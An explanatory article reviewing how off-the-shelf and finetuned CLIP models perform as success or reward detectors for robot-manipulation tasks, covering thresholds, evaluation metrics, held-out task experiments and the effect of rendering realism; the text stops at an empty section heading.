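# Zero-shot and finetuned CLIP as a success detector for unseen robot-manipulation tasks

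## What does it mean to use CLIP as a reward detector?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a sentence fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021 as a general-purpose image classifier. To use it as a reward detector, also called a success detector, someone describes the finished task in words ("the red cube is on the green cube"), and CLIP scores how well the description fits a picture from the robot's camera. The score is evidence of whether the robot has completed the task. CLIP can be used as published, without training on pictures from the robot, or after finetuning, which is further training on labelled pictures from the robot's environment. Tasks for which nobody has collected examples are the hard case, and they matter because a detector that needs new labels for every task saves little work.

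### Why a robot needs one

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A policy is the rule that maps the robot's situation to its next action. A reward function turns the resulting behaviour into numbers, and the learning algorithm changes the policy so that the numbers go up. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the only place in this formula where the designer's intention enters. If it is wrong, the robot learns the wrong thing.

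In a simulator, the reward is easy to obtain. In one task from ManiSkill, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, an arm must put a red cube on a green one, both 4 centimetres wide. The success check, a few lines in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, subtracts one cube's coordinates from the other's, then tests that the height difference is within 5 millimetres of a cube's width and that the sideways offset is at most about 33 millimetres. The red cube must also be at rest and released from the gripper. The simulator already has all of these quantities because it uses them to run the physics.

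A real robot has no such list of coordinates, only its sensors. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a retrospective on several real-robot projects, calls scoring a task in the real world "a challenging perceptual problem of its own" and describes how the projects worked around it. One team measured the angles of a door and its handle with an inertial sensor. Another used motion capture to measure the speed of a walking robot. For grasping, researchers checked the position of the gripper's fingers and compared images with and without the grasp. These methods work, but each new task needs a new one, and *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes many such solutions as "manual and tedious". Even in simulation, where coordinates are available, some goals are hard to express in code. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues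 (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, give building a house as an example. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, still name hand labelling and brittle hand-written functions as the usual sources of reward on real robots.

Rewards for finished tasks are also rare. Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues (2023) measured this for a simulated arm with three objects in *Towards a Unified Agent with Foundation Models*. Random picking and placing takes on the order of 1,000 steps to stack one object on another and more than a million to stack all three, although a perfect policy would need only two and four steps, respectively. A detector that also recognises intermediate stages, such as "The robot is grasping the red object", can reward the learner much earlier.

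A detector driven by a sentence is attractive because you can change the task by changing the text. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated humanoid to kneel using "a humanoid robot kneeling" in place of a reward function. But a sentence can leave out conditions for success. "The red cube is on the green cube" is already true while the gripper is still pressing the red cube down, and a single still image doesn't show whether a cube is moving. ManiSkill's code would count a held cube or a moving one as a failure, so even a perfect judge of the sentence would sometimes disagree with the simulator.

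### How CLIP scores a sentence against an image

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. ViT-B/32 is a small version of CLIP used repeatedly in the robot experiments. Its image encoder cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels and passes them through a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, to produce an embedding of 512 numbers. The two encoders work separately, so an image gets the same embedding whatever sentence it is compared with.

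What ties the two together is the training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes a set of 400 million image–text pairs from the web and a simple exercise: predict which caption goes with which image. At each step the training program takes a batch of N pairs, computes all the embeddings, and fills an N×N table with the similarity of every image to every caption. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and the other N² − N are mismatches. For image i the loss is

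−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i to caption j, and τ is a "temperature" that controls how sharply the formula responds to small differences. The loss is low when the image's own caption beats the other captions in its row. A matching term does the same for each caption down its column. This is the "contrastive" part of the name, and the same loss can serve again when researchers finetune CLIP on robot pictures.

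The similarity itself is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For a camera image o and a sentence l, with f as the image encoder and g as the text encoder,

s(o, l) = f(o) · g(l) / (‖f(o)‖ ‖g(l)‖)

The numerator multiplies the embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction matters. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes the usual shortcut of scaling both embeddings to length one, after which the cosine is their dot product.

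Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's scores fall in a much narrower range. Before finetuning, CLIP gave right and wrong captions very similar scores in the stacking scenes that Di Palo and colleagues used in 2023. This is unsurprising, because CLIP is trained only to score the right caption higher than the others in its batch. A score of 0.27 therefore has no built-in meaning such as "done" or "nearly done", and whoever builds the detector has to decide what it means.

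### From a score to a reward

The simplest option is to give the learning algorithm the raw score. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine as a continuous reward. Their simulated humanoid learned five of eight postures, including kneeling and the splits, from one sentence each. The score should rise as the robot gets closer to the goal, but its absolute level hardly matters, because adding 0.1 to every reward in episodes of fixed length leaves the best policy unchanged.

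In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) still use CLIP ViT-B/32 as a continuous reward, partly because it takes only about 5 milliseconds per frame, and they subtract a term for resemblance to the episode's first frame. To test whether the score climbs, they took frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion from six successful simulated episodes and checked whether the reward was positive from each frame to the next. The reward was positive for 13 of 18 transitions, compared with about nine expected by chance, and for all six jumps straight from start to finish. The sample is tiny, but the result fits a detector that can tell the beginning from the end and is less reliable in between. Cube stacking ("The red cube is stacked on the green cube") was among the tasks where the score moved least. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) argues more generally that these models' scores were not optimised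 to be smooth across consecutive robot states, which makes them useful for coarse judgements and less reliable as step-by-step rewards.

The alternative is a yes/no label. The designer picks a threshold δ, and the detector labels a frame a success if s(o, l) > δ. *Diffusion Augmented Agents* (Di Palo, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach because its robot learns by imitating its own successful episodes, so it needs a yes/no decision about whether to keep each episode.

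Baumli and colleagues add a step before the threshold. They compare the sentence with a list of other possible goals l′ and compute

p = exp(s(o, l)/τ) / Σ exp(s(o, l′)/τ)

with the sum running over the whole list, the intended goal included. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This turns the score into a relative one. Take τ = 0.01 and a frame that scores 0.27 for "the red cube is on the green cube" and 0.26 for a single alternative, "the green cube is on the red cube". The formula gives p ≈ 0.73. A gap of one hundredth has become a clear preference, which is helpful only if the gap pointed the right way to begin with.

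A success label also discards information about progress. Lee and colleagues trained reward models to output either a success label or a progress score, and used them to improve robot policies on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with progress scores did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's own reward, while policies trained with success labels did significantly worse. The reward models were generative vision-language models, which take images and a question and answer in text, so the result is only indirect evidence about CLIP.

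### A worked example

Suppose CLIP scores four frames against "the red cube is on the green cube". The numbers are invented.

| Frame | What it shows | Task achieved? | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red cube on green cube, gripper out of the way | Yes | 0.272 |
| B | Red cube on the table, touching the green cube | No | 0.267 |
| C | Red cube on green cube, gripper hiding part of it | Yes | 0.264 |
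| D | Cubes far apart | No | 0.255 |

With a threshold of 0.270, the detector labels only frame A a success and misses C. Lowering the threshold to 0.260 makes it label C a success, but also B, where the robot has not achieved the task. This kind of error is called a false positive. No threshold classifies all four frames correctly, because B scores higher than C.

A detector's precision is the share of its detected successes that are real. Its recall is the share of real successes that it finds. Its balanced accuracy is the mean of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures.

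| Threshold | Labelled a success | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.270 | A | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 75% |
| 0.265 | A, B | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 50% |
| 0.260 | A, B, C | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 75% |
| 0.250 | A, B, C, D | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 50% |

Repeating this at many thresholds on a large set of frames gives a precision–recall curve. Baumli and colleagues used such curves to compare CLIP models on recordings from a simulated house.

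The thresholds 0.270 and 0.260 tie on balanced accuracy but would reward a robot differently. At 0.270, the robot never receives a false reward, but half of its successful episodes go unrewarded. At 0.260, it receives a reward for leaving the red cube on the table. Di Palo and colleagues (2023) preferred a strict threshold because false rewards can disrupt learning, while missed successes only mean that more episodes are needed. They chose a threshold of 0.8 after finetuning. That threshold would reject every episode if applied to the invented scores above, so a threshold that suits one set of weights may be useless for another.

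Balanced accuracy doesn't reward a detector for always predicting the more common outcome. On 98 failures and 2 successes, a detector that labels every frame a failure has a plain accuracy of 98% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. The two measures are equal when half the test frames are successes, as in the test sets that Di Palo and colleagues built in 2024. Unlike balanced accuracy, precision drops as successes become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

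Choosing a good threshold for CLIP's score requires some frames for which the right answer is known. A detector with a carefully tuned threshold has therefore used a little information from the robot's environment, even if CLIP's weights are unchanged.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The literature uses "zero-shot" for two different situations. Rocamonde and colleagues use it to mean that CLIP runs with its published weights, without finetuning. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same way for generative models. Its method shows a model a video along with the statement that the robot has completed the task, and bases the reward on the probability of the answer "True", without any reward training.

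Elsewhere "zero-shot" describes a model that has trained on robot data and now faces a task outside that data. *Beyond Pixels* aims for a reward model that learns from a handful of demonstrations and then generalises "zero-shot to unseen task variants". A 2022 paper by Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell has "zero-shot reward specification" in its title, but as Rocamonde and colleagues point out, its method depends on finetuning CLIP's image encoder on a carefully built robotics dataset. Di Palo and colleagues use both meanings in one subsection of the 2024 paper, first for the off-the-shelf model and then for a CLIP finetuned on other tasks. The confusion predates this work. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* used "zero-shot" for datasets the model had not trained on, although the term in computer vision usually referred to unseen object categories at the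 time.

Anyone who confuses the two meanings will credit CLIP's web training with accuracy that came from robot data. A CLIP model finetuned on frames of a green cube on a blue one has already been trained on images of the same table, arm and camera angle. Only the red-on-green combination is new, which makes the test much easier than one where the whole scene is new.

Off-the-shelf CLIP is CLIP with its published weights and no training on data from the robot's environment. "Zero-shot CLIP" without a qualifier refers to this version. Finetuned CLIP has been trained further on labelled observations from that environment. A task is unseen if the finetuning data contain no real example of it. Images that a generative model has made or altered to show the task are synthetic observations and do not count as real examples, so a task can remain unseen even after CLIP has trained on them. Every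 task in the robot's environment is unseen for off-the-shelf CLIP, although the 400 million web images it was pretrained on very likely include some robot arms and coloured blocks.

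## How do off-the-shelf and finetuned CLIP compare on a task neither has seen?

In 2024, Di Palo and colleagues tested three versions of CLIP on tasks that none of them had seen real examples of. Off-the-shelf CLIP performed close to random guessing in two simulated block environments and considerably better in a simulated room with fruit and chairs. A CLIP finetuned on two other tasks from the same environment did worse than one also trained on synthetic examples of the new task. The experiment covers only three new tasks, one per environment, and the paper reports the accuracies only in a bar chart.

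The test comes from *Diffusion Augmented Agents*, which Di Palo and colleagues posted in July 2024 and published in the proceedings of a conference on lifelong learning agents in 2025. Most of the paper is about a robot that learns one task after another and reuses its old recordings. The reward-detector experiment tests CLIP on still images, without any robot learning.

### Three simulated environments

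RGB Stacking is a benchmark from *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021). In the original task, a robot arm faces a basket holding a red, a green and a blue object, and must put the red object on the blue one while the green one serves as a distraction and an obstacle. The stack counts as a success if the red object is above the blue one and their centres line up vertically within set limits. The 2021 objects included slanted and nearly cylindrical shapes, whereas Di Palo and colleagues describe theirs as cubes and vary which colour goes on which. The images come from a fixed camera at the robot's shoulder.

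In Language Table, from *Interactive Language* (2022), an arm with a short rod at its end pushes blocks around a board. The original environment has eight blocks, two of each colour, in shapes such as stars and crescents. If all eight are on the board, four pairs fit the sentence "Put the red block near the blue block". When the task is to push one block to another, the simulator counts a success if the distance between them falls below a threshold, which the word "near" doesn't specify. CLIP can learn roughly where that threshold lies from finetuning on labelled frames, but not from web captions.

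Room is a navigation task in which the agent drives around a furnished room with a first-person camera, picks up an object by coming close to it, and puts it on a chair by coming close to the chair. Di Palo and colleagues took inspiration from the Playhouse, a simulated home that *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes as a random arrangement of rooms with furniture, household objects and toys.

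For each environment they chose two training tasks and held out a third:

| Environment | Training tasks | Held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| RGB Stacking | Green cube on blue cube; blue cube on red cube | Red cube on green cube |
| Language Table | Green block near blue block; yellow block near blue block | Red block near blue block |
| Room | Lemon on red chair; banana on blue chair | Apple on gray chair |

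The paper's symbols for these tasks contain errors. The symbol for the held-out stacking task has the subscripts for red and blue, although the instruction beside it refers to the red and green cubes. This could mislead a reader, because a later experiment in the paper does use red on blue. The symbol for red near blue repeats the subscripts for yellow and blue, and has "RGB" where the abbreviation for Language Table should be. It is safer to rely on the written instructions and the chart's caption, which places the held-out task at the left of each panel.

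### Three versions of CLIP

All three detectors start from CLIP ViT-B/32. Each environment supplied 100 observations per training task, every one showing the task completed.

Off-the-shelf CLIP used none of the 200 real observations. One finetuned version trained on them, and the other trained on the same 200 plus synthetic examples of the held-out task. An image generator made the synthetic examples by repainting objects in the real observations, for instance turning a green block red.

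Di Palo and colleagues tested on 100 new observations, 50 of which showed the held-out task completed, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They ran the whole procedure three times in each environment, with different training and test sets, and plotted the mean and standard deviation. They also measured accuracy on the training tasks, to check that the synthetic images had not reduced it.

The wording of the task descriptions may have put off-the-shelf CLIP at a small disadvantage. The paper lists the tasks as commands ("Stack the red cube on the green cube"), while its other examples of sentences for CLIP are statements ("The robot is grasping the red cube"). CLIP was pretrained on web captions, which are usually descriptions rather than commands. If the commands were CLIP's text input, finetuning would have let the model adjust to them, while the off-the-shelf version had no such training.

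### What the chart and text report

Anyone who quotes a percentage from this experiment has estimated it by eye from the height of a bar. The text supports a ranking and some rough descriptions of size:

| Environment | Off-the-shelf CLIP on the held-out task | Gain from synthetic examples on the held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| RGB Stacking | Close to random guessing | Large |
| Language Table | Close to random guessing | Large |
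| Room | Considerably stronger | Present, but smaller |

The version of CLIP trained with synthetic examples did better on the held-out task than the version trained without them, and the two did equally well on the training tasks.

The paper's text does not rank off-the-shelf CLIP against CLIP finetuned only on other tasks, but it ranks the version with synthetic examples above both. Its conclusion says that traditional approaches "fail to generalize" to unseen tasks. This is good support for saying that 200 real images of other tasks were not enough in the block environments, but much weaker support for any particular estimate of how much those images helped.

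An accuracy near 50% can also mean that CLIP's scores for successes and failures overlap too much for any threshold to separate them, or that the scores separate well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Di Palo and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a validation set split off from the finetuning data. For the CLIP finetuned only on other tasks, those data contain no example of the held-out task, so the detector has to use a threshold chosen for other tasks' sentences.

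In an invented example, successes on the held-out task score between 0.6 and 0.7, failures score between 0.3 and 0.5, and the training tasks led to a threshold of 0.8. The detector would reject all 100 test images and get 50% accuracy, although a threshold of 0.55 would have produced no errors. Synthetic examples might help partly by improving the threshold. Accuracy alone can't show how much of the gain came from that, but a precision–recall curve for each version would have.

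For off-the-shelf CLIP, overlap looks like the better explanation. The paper's appendix shows the scores before and after finetuning, and presents finetuning as what makes a usable threshold possible, as it did in the 2023 stacking scenes.

### How precise is a test on 100 images?

If a detector's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

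√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A detector that guesses at random would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of such tests. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error falls to 3 points. Averaging over three separate test sets reduces the standard error at p = 0.5 to about 2.9 points, so a measured average of 50% would still be compatible with a true accuracy of about 55%. If several images came from the same episode, the real uncertainty would be larger because those images would resemble one another.

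The error bars in the chart show the scatter between three complete runs. That scatter includes the effect of changing the training images, but three runs give only a rough estimate of its size. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value.

Comparing two detectors on the same images is somewhat more precise, because only the images on which they disagree matter. If they disagree on 20 of the 100 images and neither is really better, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of √20/100, or about 4.5 points. If one detector is right on 12 of those 20 images and the other on 8, the resulting 4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

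Sampling error of this size is unlikely to explain the block environments' gains, which the paper presents as large. It could more easily explain the gain in Room, where the advantage of synthetic examples was smaller. These calculations only cover the choice of images. With one held-out task per environment, we can't calculate how much the result would change with another task.

### How new were the held-out tasks?

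Every held-out task uses the same relation as its training tasks, "on" for the cubes and "near" for the blocks, and only the objects change. The method more or less requires this, because its image generator replaces an object with another of similar shape and leaves the geometry alone. It can turn a green block near a blue one into a red block near a blue one, but it can't turn "near" into "left of". The experiment therefore tests new combinations of objects, and it doesn't show whether finetuned CLIP could detect a relation missing from its training data.

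How much the held-out task differs from the training tasks also varies by environment. The wording changes least in Language Table, where blue stays as the reference block and red replaces green or yellow. In Room, neither the fruit nor the chair colour appears in the training sentences. In RGB Stacking, all three colours appear in training, but green is used only as the upper cube and red only as the lower one, and the held-out task reverses these roles.

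That reversal matters because the finetuning data, as the paper describes them, are completed tasks, each with its own sentence. To match the 200 stacking images to the right sentences, CLIP only has to distinguish a green top cube from a blue one. It could match them all correctly without learning anything about what is underneath, and the rule would be no use for a stack with red on top. Nobody has shown that finetuned CLIP took this shortcut here, but the training tasks don't rule it out. Examples of failure would make such shortcuts harder. *Robometer* (2026), a more recent work on general-purpose reward models, trains on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot body, including failed attempts.

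Three cubes can form six different two-cube stacks. Di Palo and colleagues trained on two of these and tested on a third. The remaining three reverse the order of the cubes in those stacks: blue on green, red on blue, and green on red. Testing red on green against green on red would have shown directly whether a detector registers which cube is on top. The relation "near" can't test this, because if a red block is near a blue one, the blue one is also near the red one.

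The original Language Table benchmark is far more varied, with 696 task conditions in five families. Only 56 of them involve pushing one block to another. Another 448 involve moving a block to a particular side or corner of another block, which would have been a much harder test of spatial language.

In 2023, Di Palo and colleagues finetuned CLIP on the same objects the robot then stacked, and they proposed leaving some objects out as future work. The 2024 stacking test does this only in part, because it leaves out a combination of cubes but keeps the cubes themselves in the training images.

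### Why was Room easier?

Di Palo and colleagues attribute off-the-shelf CLIP's better result in Room to its familiar objects. The simulator is crude, but its pictures of fruit and furniture are closer to the web images CLIP was trained on. On this account, the block scenes are hard because they look unlike those images.

Two observations in their appendix could support a different explanation. They report that off-the-shelf CLIP has trouble with "precise configurations of objects", a problem that could arise in a photograph as easily as in a render. They also note that precise geometric relations are fundamental in the two block environments. Room may require much less precision. Its camera moves with the agent, so a frame from an unfinished task may show no apple or no gray chair, and recognising the objects would then be enough to reject it. In the basket, the red and green cubes are both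 present before, during and after the stacking, so recognising them is not enough to tell whether the task is finished.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a detector that recognises objects perfectly and ignores their arrangement. It labels a frame a success whenever all the named objects are visible. If they are visible in every successful frame, and a share q of the failures lacks at least one of them, its accuracy on a balanced test is

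(1 + q)/2

When every frame has the same cubes, the detector gets 50%, the same as guessing. If half of the failures in Room lack the apple or the gray chair, it gets 75%, and if all of them do, it gets 100%. This detector would therefore score near chance with blocks and much better in Room, as in the paper, even if the images from both looked equally familiar.

Whether that happened depends on what the failure images showed, and the paper reports only that half of the test observations do not show the goal. If the failures in Room were lemons on red chairs, CLIP only needed to tell fruit and colours apart. If they showed an apple on the floor beside a gray chair, CLIP also needed to recognise the relation between the objects, which would support the familiarity explanation a good deal more.

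The object-recognition account has some independent support. In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (2022), Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell argued that CLIP-like models are quite effective at identifying what a goal involves, and they built a separate module for where things should be. Room's images also came from a low-fidelity simulator, which is weak evidence against the idea that crude rendering alone makes CLIP fail. Familiarity could still contribute, because an apple on a chair is a more ordinary subject for a captioned photograph than three cubes in a robot's basket.

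The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because content and task type change together:

| | Recognising the objects may be enough | The arrangement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit and furniture | Room | No test |
| Coloured blocks | No test | RGB Stacking, Language Table |

The viewpoint also changes. The agent in Room finishes close to the chair, while a fixed camera records the block scenes, so the relevant objects may take up different shares of the picture.

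Any of three further tests would help show whether off-the-shelf CLIP struggles with the appearance of the stacking images or with the arrangement of the cubes. The first would test whether it can distinguish an apple on a gray chair from an apple under it, where the content is familiar and only the arrangement differs. The second would remove a cube from half of the basket scenes and test only whether CLIP can detect its presence. The third would keep the block arrangements and change their appearance. On the project's website, Di Palo, Hasenclever and colleagues show an extended version of their image generator turning low-fidelity simulated rooms into photorealistic ones with the same geometrical structure. If doing the same to the stacking images raised off-the-shelf CLIP's accuracy well above 50%, appearance would be a large part of the problem. If accuracy stayed near 50%, the difficulty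 would more likely lie in the arrangement of the cubes.

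## How much does accuracy depend on how realistic the simulator looks?

Whether CLIP works as a reward can depend on how realistic the rendering is, but realism alone doesn't make CLIP accurate. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues changed the textures in two simulated environments and got much better results from the same model. But in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022), Cui, Niekum and colleagues found that CLIP was barely better than chance at identifying finished tasks in real video.

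Better textures narrow only the part of the domain gap between a simulator and CLIP's training data that comes from rendering style. The simulator's images may also show unfamiliar objects, or familiar ones from an unusual viewpoint, and the task description may be unlike the web captions that CLIP trained on.

### A plain and a textured mountain

In MountainCar, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb to a flag on the hilltop. The usual rendering draws the hill as a thin curve on a white background. Rocamonde and colleagues made a second version with textures on the mountain and the car. In both versions, CLIP compared each frame with the sentence "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". The researchers also tried a correction that uses a second, neutral sentence. A number α between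 0 and 1 sets the strength of the correction.

They then plotted CLIP's reward against the car's horizontal position. In the plain version, the reward peaked in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve was too irregular to guide the car there. With textures and a strong correction, the reward increased with the height of the hill. They could not train a successful agent on the plain version, but agents trained on the textured version reached a 100% success rate for most values of α.

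The textures made the image more realistic, but they also turned a thin curve into a recognisable mountain. The curve hardly looked like a mountain, so it gave CLIP little to match with the word "mountain". Either change may have affected accuracy, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The CartPole results in the same paper suggest that a plain drawing can be good enough. The agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the standard rendering is a few flat shapes. CLIP's reward for "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" was highest when the pole was upright, and the agents again reached 100%.

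The MountainCar result is also weaker evidence about success detection than about continuous rewards. The plain version's reward still peaked near the flag, so a yes/no threshold might have worked there, but the experiment did not include one.

### Textures on a simulated humanoid

For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues changed the colours of the body and the background to look more realistic. They also replaced the original camera, which moves with the humanoid, with a fixed one pointing slightly downwards. They measured the effect on kneeling:

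| Textures | Camera | Success rate for kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Modified | Original | 91% |
| Modified | Modified | 100% |

One author watched the episodes and counted a success if the humanoid was kneeling for at least half the time. The new textures raised the success rate by 55 percentage points, and the new camera added 9 more. There was no test of the new camera with the old textures, so the camera might have helped more if it had been added first. New colours can also make a body stand out better from its background, which would help even if they looked no more realistic.

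CLIP worked to some extent even with the original rendering, where the humanoid learned to kneel in about a third of episodes. Realistic textures were not enough for every posture. With both changes, the humanoid put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes and never crossed its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't tell these postures from ordinary standing. With smaller versions of CLIP, the humanoid failed even to kneel.

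### Words and pictures as goals in one kitchen

Cui and colleagues kept the rendering fixed and changed how they described the goal. They used Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm turns burner knobs and opens doors and a microwave. Their recordings came from trained policies with random noise added to the actions, and so included both successes and failures.

The goal could be an instruction in words, a set of images from the internet, or images of the finished task in the same simulated kitchen. For image goals, the score compared the change in the robot's view with the change that the user wanted:

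cos( f(oₜ) − f(o₀), f(g) − f(g₀) )

Here f is the image encoder, oₜ is the current frame and o₀ is the first frame of the episode. The goal image g shows the finished task, such as an open microwave, and g₀ shows the starting state, such as a closed one. The comparison for text goals was similar, but used CLIP's text encoder to embed the goal.

Cui and colleagues ranked all the frames by score and calculated what share of the top 25 showed the finished task. This "top-25 success rate" is the precision a detector would have if its threshold sat just below the 25th-highest score. Picking frames at random would give the share of finished frames in the recordings. The results for CLIP, in the setting where it did best overall, were:

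| Task | Random choice | Text | Internet images | Same-scene images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner knob 2 | 4.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Burner knob 3 | 10.9% | 0% | 17.7% | 98% |
| Left door | 5.7% | 8% | 77.0% | 91% |
| Right door | 5.3% | 46% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Sliding door | 33.4% | 4% | 80.3% | 62% |
| Microwave | 8.0% | 1% | 92.0% | 94% |
| Average | 11.4% | 9.8% | 60.7% | 90.8% |

On average, about 23 of the top 25 frames were correct with same-scene images, 15 with internet images, and two or three with text, which is about as many as random choice would give.

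The robot's frames and their embeddings were the same in every column. Goal images could find the right frames, which would have been impossible if the simulated look had erased the difference between an open and a closed microwave from those embeddings. The image encoder therefore separates finished states from unfinished ones, and the failure comes from matching them to text. Internet images also did well, even though they look different from the simulator's images.

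The comparison somewhat favors goal images, because they contain far more detail than a short instruction. Same-scene images also share their background, lighting and camera with the frames CLIP has to identify. This probably mattered for the burner knobs, where CLIP was nearly perfect with same-scene images but identified few of the frames showing the completed task when given internet images.

The average for text also combines very different results. Text was far better than chance for the right door and far worse than chance for the sliding door, where CLIP must have ranked many unfinished frames above finished ones. Neighbouring frames of a recording look almost identical, so the top 25 may come from only a few episodes, and the results for a single task can vary widely. Pooling the recordings of all the tasks made the problem harder, and the text goals then found no finished frames.

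*RoboCLIP* had the same problem in the same kitchen with a different model. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used S3D, a video model trained on clips of people doing everyday tasks, and gave the robot one reward at the end of each episode. In Metaworld, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, the model's scores correlated best with the true rewards when they used the correct description of each task. A robot then learned to close a drawer, close a box and push a button from text-based rewards. In Franka Kitchen, they judged the model and the environment too poorly matched for text, so they used a single video of the finished task instead, and the robot learned three tasks this way.

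So text rewards can work in a simulator if the model connects the simulator's images with the right words. Simulated rendering alone can't be the obstacle, because Metaworld is a simulator too. Sontakke and colleagues didn't isolate what made Metaworld easier. Their check also needs recordings with known rewards, which a robot without a reward function doesn't have.

They also tried CLIP on the last frame of each episode and found no useful signal. They suggest this is because a still image lacks information about motion. However, the paper describes this CLIP as trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. OpenAI trained its CLIP on captioned images from the web, so it is unclear which model failed.

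### CLIP on real video

If unrealistic images were the main problem, CLIP should do better on real ones. Cui and colleagues tested this with videos of people opening doors, drawers, boxes, fridges, laptops, washing machines and ovens. The goals were either real video frames or rendered images of similar objects. They compared CLIP with ResNet-50, an image encoder trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and MoCo, trained on ImageNet without the labels.

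| Image encoder | Real goal images | Rendered goal images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7% | 52.0% |
| MoCo | 89.6% | 63.9% |

These are again top-25 success rates, but they can't be compared directly with the kitchen rates because finished frames were much more common in the video clips. Cui and colleagues describe CLIP's result with real goal images as only marginally better than random guessing.

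CLIP performed about as well with rendered goal images as with real ones, but it was already close to chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The other two encoders lost about 38 and 26 points when the goals were rendered, so a mismatch in style can greatly reduce accuracy.

Still, neither rendering nor text can explain CLIP's poor result with real goal images, because the test used no rendered images and the goals weren't given as text. The hand-held cameras and the hands that often covered part of the object must have made the task harder, but ResNet-50 and MoCo did far better on the same clips. In the simulated kitchen, CLIP had beaten both of them with same-scene images. If realism alone explained the results, we would expect the reverse. Off-the-shelf CLIP has also failed on images from real robots.

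### Rendering style

Whether an image is unrealistic for CLIP depends on the images it was trained on. In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's unusual robustness to changes in image style back to its training data, and later work has tried to find out which part of that data matters.

OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 recognises about 63% of ImageNet's photographs and 42% of sketches of the same thousand categories. The drop is substantial, but 42% is still hundreds of times better than guessing. The web contains many near-copies of the test sketches, but they explain little of this accuracy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69% on those with a near-duplicate. But when they removed 8.3 million images that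 closely resembled the test sketches and retrained CLIP, accuracy only fell from 50.2% to 44.8%.

Their pruned dataset still contained many other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They trained one CLIP on 57 million natural images and another on a random sample of the same size, which included drawings and paintings:

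| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on drawings, paintings and similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings when its training data contained none. This is good evidence that CLIP needs training examples in a style to do well on it, and doesn't simply learn to ignore style.

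This study counts photographs and high-quality renders with fine textures as natural, and images with flat or simplified textures as renditions. By this standard, adding textures to MountainCar moved it closer to the natural images. At least 7.9% of the web images in the collection that the study drew on were renditions, so a flat-coloured cube may be in a style that is less familiar but not unknown.

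Finetuned CLIP can still perform better in some environments than in others. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) finetuned CLIP reward models for three games and measured precision of 98% in Crafter, 83–88% in Montezuma and 70–73% in Minigrid. The paper attributes the low precision in Minigrid to the game's "abstract and cartoonish" look. But Crafter's simple pixel art isn't photorealistic either. Part of the difference could also come from how common successes were in each game's test data.

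### Unfamiliar objects and viewpoints

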